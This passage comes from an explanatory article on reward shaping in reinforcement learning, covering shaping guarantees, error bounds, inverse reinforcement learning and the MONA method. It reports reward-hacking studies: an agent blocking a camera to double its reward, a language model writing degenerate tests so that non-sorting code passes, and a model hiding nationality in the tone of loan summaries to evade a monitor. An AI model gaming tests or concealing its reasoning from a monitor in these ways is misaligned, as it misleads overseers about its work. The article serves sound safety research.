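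Tan and colleagues assume that experts make steady progress, which avoids the problem if the videos are clean. They also train the network to make low, uncertain predictions for states that the robot itself reaches. This keeps the network from rating unfamiliar scenes highly, but it may also cause the network to underrate real recoveries. For example, if no expert ever dropped the cup, the videos show nothing like picking it up from the floor, and the robot may get little reward for doing so.

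### What a wrong estimate costs

Müller and Kudenko directly tested how wrong labels affect learning. In the door-opening task, they replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate and correct ones otherwise, and they ran each setting 20 times. Labels that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. When labels were wrong more often than right, the robot at first learned more slowly than it did without shaping, but it still learned to open the door even when every label was wrong. All the shaped learners eventually overtook the unshaped one, perhaps because even a push in the wrong direction made the robot explore more than random movement did.

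An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, learns a score from the same kind of labels and uses it directly as a reward. For a fair comparison, Müller and Kudenko added this score to the task reward. Adding it helped in two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning in the other three, where the robot could settle on a worse policy. In the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, RL-VLM-F did worse than the unshaped learner, while the potential-based version did better than the unshaped learner.

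If the progress reward takes the correct difference form, errors in the progress estimate slow learning. The delay can still be serious, since a robot with limited training time may never reach the goal. But more experience can make up for it, which isn't the case when the error is part of what the learner is maximising.

When the terminal potential is kept, errors in Φ in the middle of an attempt still cancel out of the total reward, but if Φ is too high at the final state, the total is too high as well. Suppose a judge scores an unsent draft of an email at 0.9 when the right score is 0.5. With a weight of 0.5 on final progress, an attempt that stops there receives 0.2 too much reward. The judge's average accuracy understates this risk, because training favours attempts that end in the states the judge overrates most.

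When the estimate is the only reward, no other reward can outweigh its errors. A robot trained as in *ProgAgent* on the video of the dropped cup would still get the most reward for placing the cup on the table. But until it learned to do that, it would get more reward for dropping the cup than for holding on to it.

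## What the guarantee does not protect

A task reward written by a person can be wrong, just as a learned estimate can, and potential-based shaping does nothing to correct it.

### A wrong task reward stays wrong

Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it preserves both the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns. If a bad policy has a higher expected return than a good one under the task reward, it also does under the shaped reward, by the same margin.

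*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox that illustrates the problem. The designer wants an agent to push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and earn the reward twice.

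Suppose the intended run takes 6 steps and the trick takes 20, with no discounting. Their returns are 0.94 and 1.80. Let the potential be the value of the intended behaviour, which is an excellent measure of progress towards the designer's goal. With a terminal potential of zero, shaping subtracts 0.94 from both returns and leaves 0 and 0.86, so blocking the camera is still better. The potential may delay the discovery of the trick, because early steps towards the camera lower it, but a learner that explores enough will still find it.

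### Training that stops short of the optimum

The guarantee does extend to some imperfect policies. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that chooses each action with a probability proportional to

e^{βA*(s,a)}, where A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

The advantage, A*, is Q* minus V*, and a larger β makes mistakes rarer. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both Q* and V*, so it leaves the advantage and the agent's choices unchanged. Shaping also doesn't change which policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is the policy soft actor-critic aims to learn. Yet in the robot experiments of Cheng and colleagues, soft actor-critic did worse with shaping than without it, so shaping can make a policy harder to learn even when it leaves that policy unchanged.

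The general reason, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), is that in practice the choice of network and the exploration method keep a learner from reaching the true optimum in a reasonable time. The resulting policy depends on the course of training, which shaping affects.

This happens, for example, in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) proves that shaping doesn't change the average update in these methods but can make individual updates noisier. Suppose a learner chooses with equal probability between a good action that earns 1 and a bad action that earns 0. In the simplest method, its preference for the good action changes by half the return after the good action and by minus half the return after the bad one. Shaping subtracts the state's potential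 from both returns.

| Potential of the state | Update after the good action | Update after the bad action | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

With a potential of −10, a shaped learner needs 441 times as many trials as an unshaped one to estimate the average update equally well. Most learners reduce the noise in their updates by subtracting their own estimate of the state's value, but that estimate first has to adjust to the potential.

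Exploration matters even more when rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the uncorrected exploration bonus changes the optimal policy and leads agents into risky play that researchers call "dancing with skulls". Forbes and colleagues' agents still scored higher with this bonus than with GRM, which preserves the optimal policies. None of these agents played close to optimally, so a guarantee about optimal policies gave no basis for predicting which would score higher.

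### Signals that are almost potential-based

An error of 100 in the potential at some state leaves the optimal policies unchanged. An error of 0.01 in the difference between potentials may not. To see how much damage it can do, write the signal as

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + e,

where the error e is between −ε and ε at every step. Φ is bounded, and zero at terminal states.

Let J(π) be the expected task return of policy π, and D(π) the expected discounted total of its errors. Because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), D(π) lies between −ε/(1 − γ) and ε/(1 − γ). The learner's total reward is J(π) + D(π) minus the average starting potential, which is the same for every policy. If π* is the best policy for the task and π̂ is the best for the learner's total reward, then

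J(π̂) + D(π̂) ≥ J(π*) + D(π*),

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ D(π̂) − D(π*) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss is 0.02/0.01 = 2. If the only task reward is 1 for success, no policy can lose more than 1, so the limit is uninformative. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the designer would have to keep the error at every step at or below 0.0005.

Small errors in the reward can change which policy is best, so the danger is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 can finish on its next step for a reward of 1. If the error is −0.01 on that step and +0.01 on every step spent waiting, finishing is worth 0.99 and waiting forever is worth 1, so the best policy under this reward never finishes.

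Rounding each score to the nearest tenth doesn't cause such errors, because the rounded score is still a function of the state. But a judge may rate the same state slightly higher as the result of one move than as the starting point of the next. The learner then gains a little extra reward at every step, no matter how many steps it takes. Subtracting the score the state received on arrival, which is the rule for potentials that change during training, prevents this too. The reward code that language models wrote for Wang and colleagues is much further from the required form, since it can include penalties for standing still and doesn't apply the discount factor to the new state's score.

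Weighted A* has a more useful bound, because its route is at most w times as long as the shortest one. With w = 1.02, the extra length is at most 2%, whether the route is 10 units long or 10,000. The shaping bound is a fixed amount that ignores what the task is worth and grows with the learner's horizon. (HuRL's bias bound also contains 1/(1 − γ), but its ε is the error in the estimate itself, which exact shaping tolerates at any size.)

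Shaping has a multiplicative bound too if every step has a cost and the error is at most a fraction δ of that cost. Apart from the constant starting potential, each policy's total cost then appears between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times its true value. The policy that looks cheapest therefore costs at most

(1 + δ)/(1 − δ)

times the optimum. If each step costs 1 and the error is at most 0.01, the loss is about 2%. A sparse reward gives no such protection. Most of its steps have a reward of 0, so even a tiny error is larger than the reward it distorts.

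### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning programs try to infer a reward by watching an expert act. Since shaping doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, these programs can't tell from optimal behaviour alone whether the expert's reward contains a shaping term.

On the street map with junctions A and B, a traveller who always goes through A may have rewards of −3 and −5 for the two streets. Adding a potential of 100 at A, and 0 elsewhere, changes these to 97 and −105. The total is still −8, and the traveller takes the same route. But if a program infers the changed rewards and passes them to a learner whose trip can end at A, the learner will stop there and keep the 97.

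Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much remains uncertain. In a given task, rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

E[R₂ + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action in every state, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ is the optimal value function under R₂. It can take any value at each non-terminal state, which accounts for the unknown potential. The inequality leaves further uncertainty, because an expert who never goes through B doesn't reveal whether that route is worth −10 or −1,000.

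An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who doesn't. If the probability of each action follows the exponential formula with a known β, an observer can work out how bad each mistake is from how often the expert makes it. The observer still can't recover the potential, because shaping doesn't affect the advantage. Nor can the observer separate the rewards for different outcomes of the same action, because only their average affects the expert's choices.

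This last uncertainty matters when the environment changes. A potential-based term is safe under any transition probabilities, but an average over outcomes depends on them. If a simulated robot never slips, its behaviour contains no information about the reward for slipping, so a program could infer any value for that reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the real world's probabilities differ from the simulator's, the expected reward of an action can take any value.

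Comparisons between partial runs can reveal the potential, because the total reward of a run that stops halfway still includes the potential of its last state, which a complete run would have cancelled. With unlimited data and a known pattern of random errors in people's judgements, such comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition. This result assumes that people compare only the rewards already collected, but Farquhar and colleagues cite research finding that human feedback often also includes a judgement about the future.

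### Letting an overseer's judgement change the optimum

Farquhar and colleagues use such judgements deliberately. In their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), the agent chooses the action with the highest

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The agent ignores its own later rewards, so it plans ahead only in ways that the overseer approves of. They call approval a kind of reward shaping, but unlike a potential, it is meant to change which policy is best.

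In Camera Dropbox, the approval can be the value of the intended behaviour, the same function that failed as a potential. A first step towards the hole leaves five steps to go, so it scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A first step away from the hole, towards blocking the camera, leaves seven steps and scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92, so the agent heads for the hole. Subtracting the current state's potential, as shaping does, would lower both scores equally. The same shaped reward therefore produces the intended behaviour in a learner that looks one step ahead and the trick in a learner that maximises the whole return.

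In experiments with a neural network, ordinary training produced a policy that blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The policy trained with MONA never blocked the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives these final rates from the published data. MONA also removed the blocking behaviour when training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, so it does more than steer exploration away from that behaviour.

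Two further experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the code influence how the model wrote the tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to exploit this by writing tests that incorrect code could pass. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs per method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The starting conditions were artificial because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer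 so that training had something to improve.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model given ordinary training exceeded that without triggering the monitor, by describing similar finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. Changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced its reward. The model trained with MONA stayed at about 0.4, and the same change had no effect on its reward.

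The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. Basing approval on a perfect forecast of the task reward would be no safer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A is the true optimal value of the next state, MONA finds the optimal policy for the task reward, which would include any trick the reward allows.

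Potential-based shaping therefore relies on the task reward, but with enough training it works despite any error in the estimate of progress. MONA relies instead on the overseer's estimate, and protects against flaws in the task reward that an agent can exploit only by planning over several steps. If the overseer overrates a bad action, a MONA agent may keep choosing it, and later rewards won't correct the mistake. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

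Trusting the overseer limits performance. If approval equals the value of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, but it is unlikely to find good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. They present MONA as preparation for agents whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

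Heath tested a trained model as the overseer. Two simple classifiers predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to the trick, and the difference between their predictions served as approval. The best run never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything would rarely manage the trick either. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. With longer training, the agent might become competent or start using the trick.
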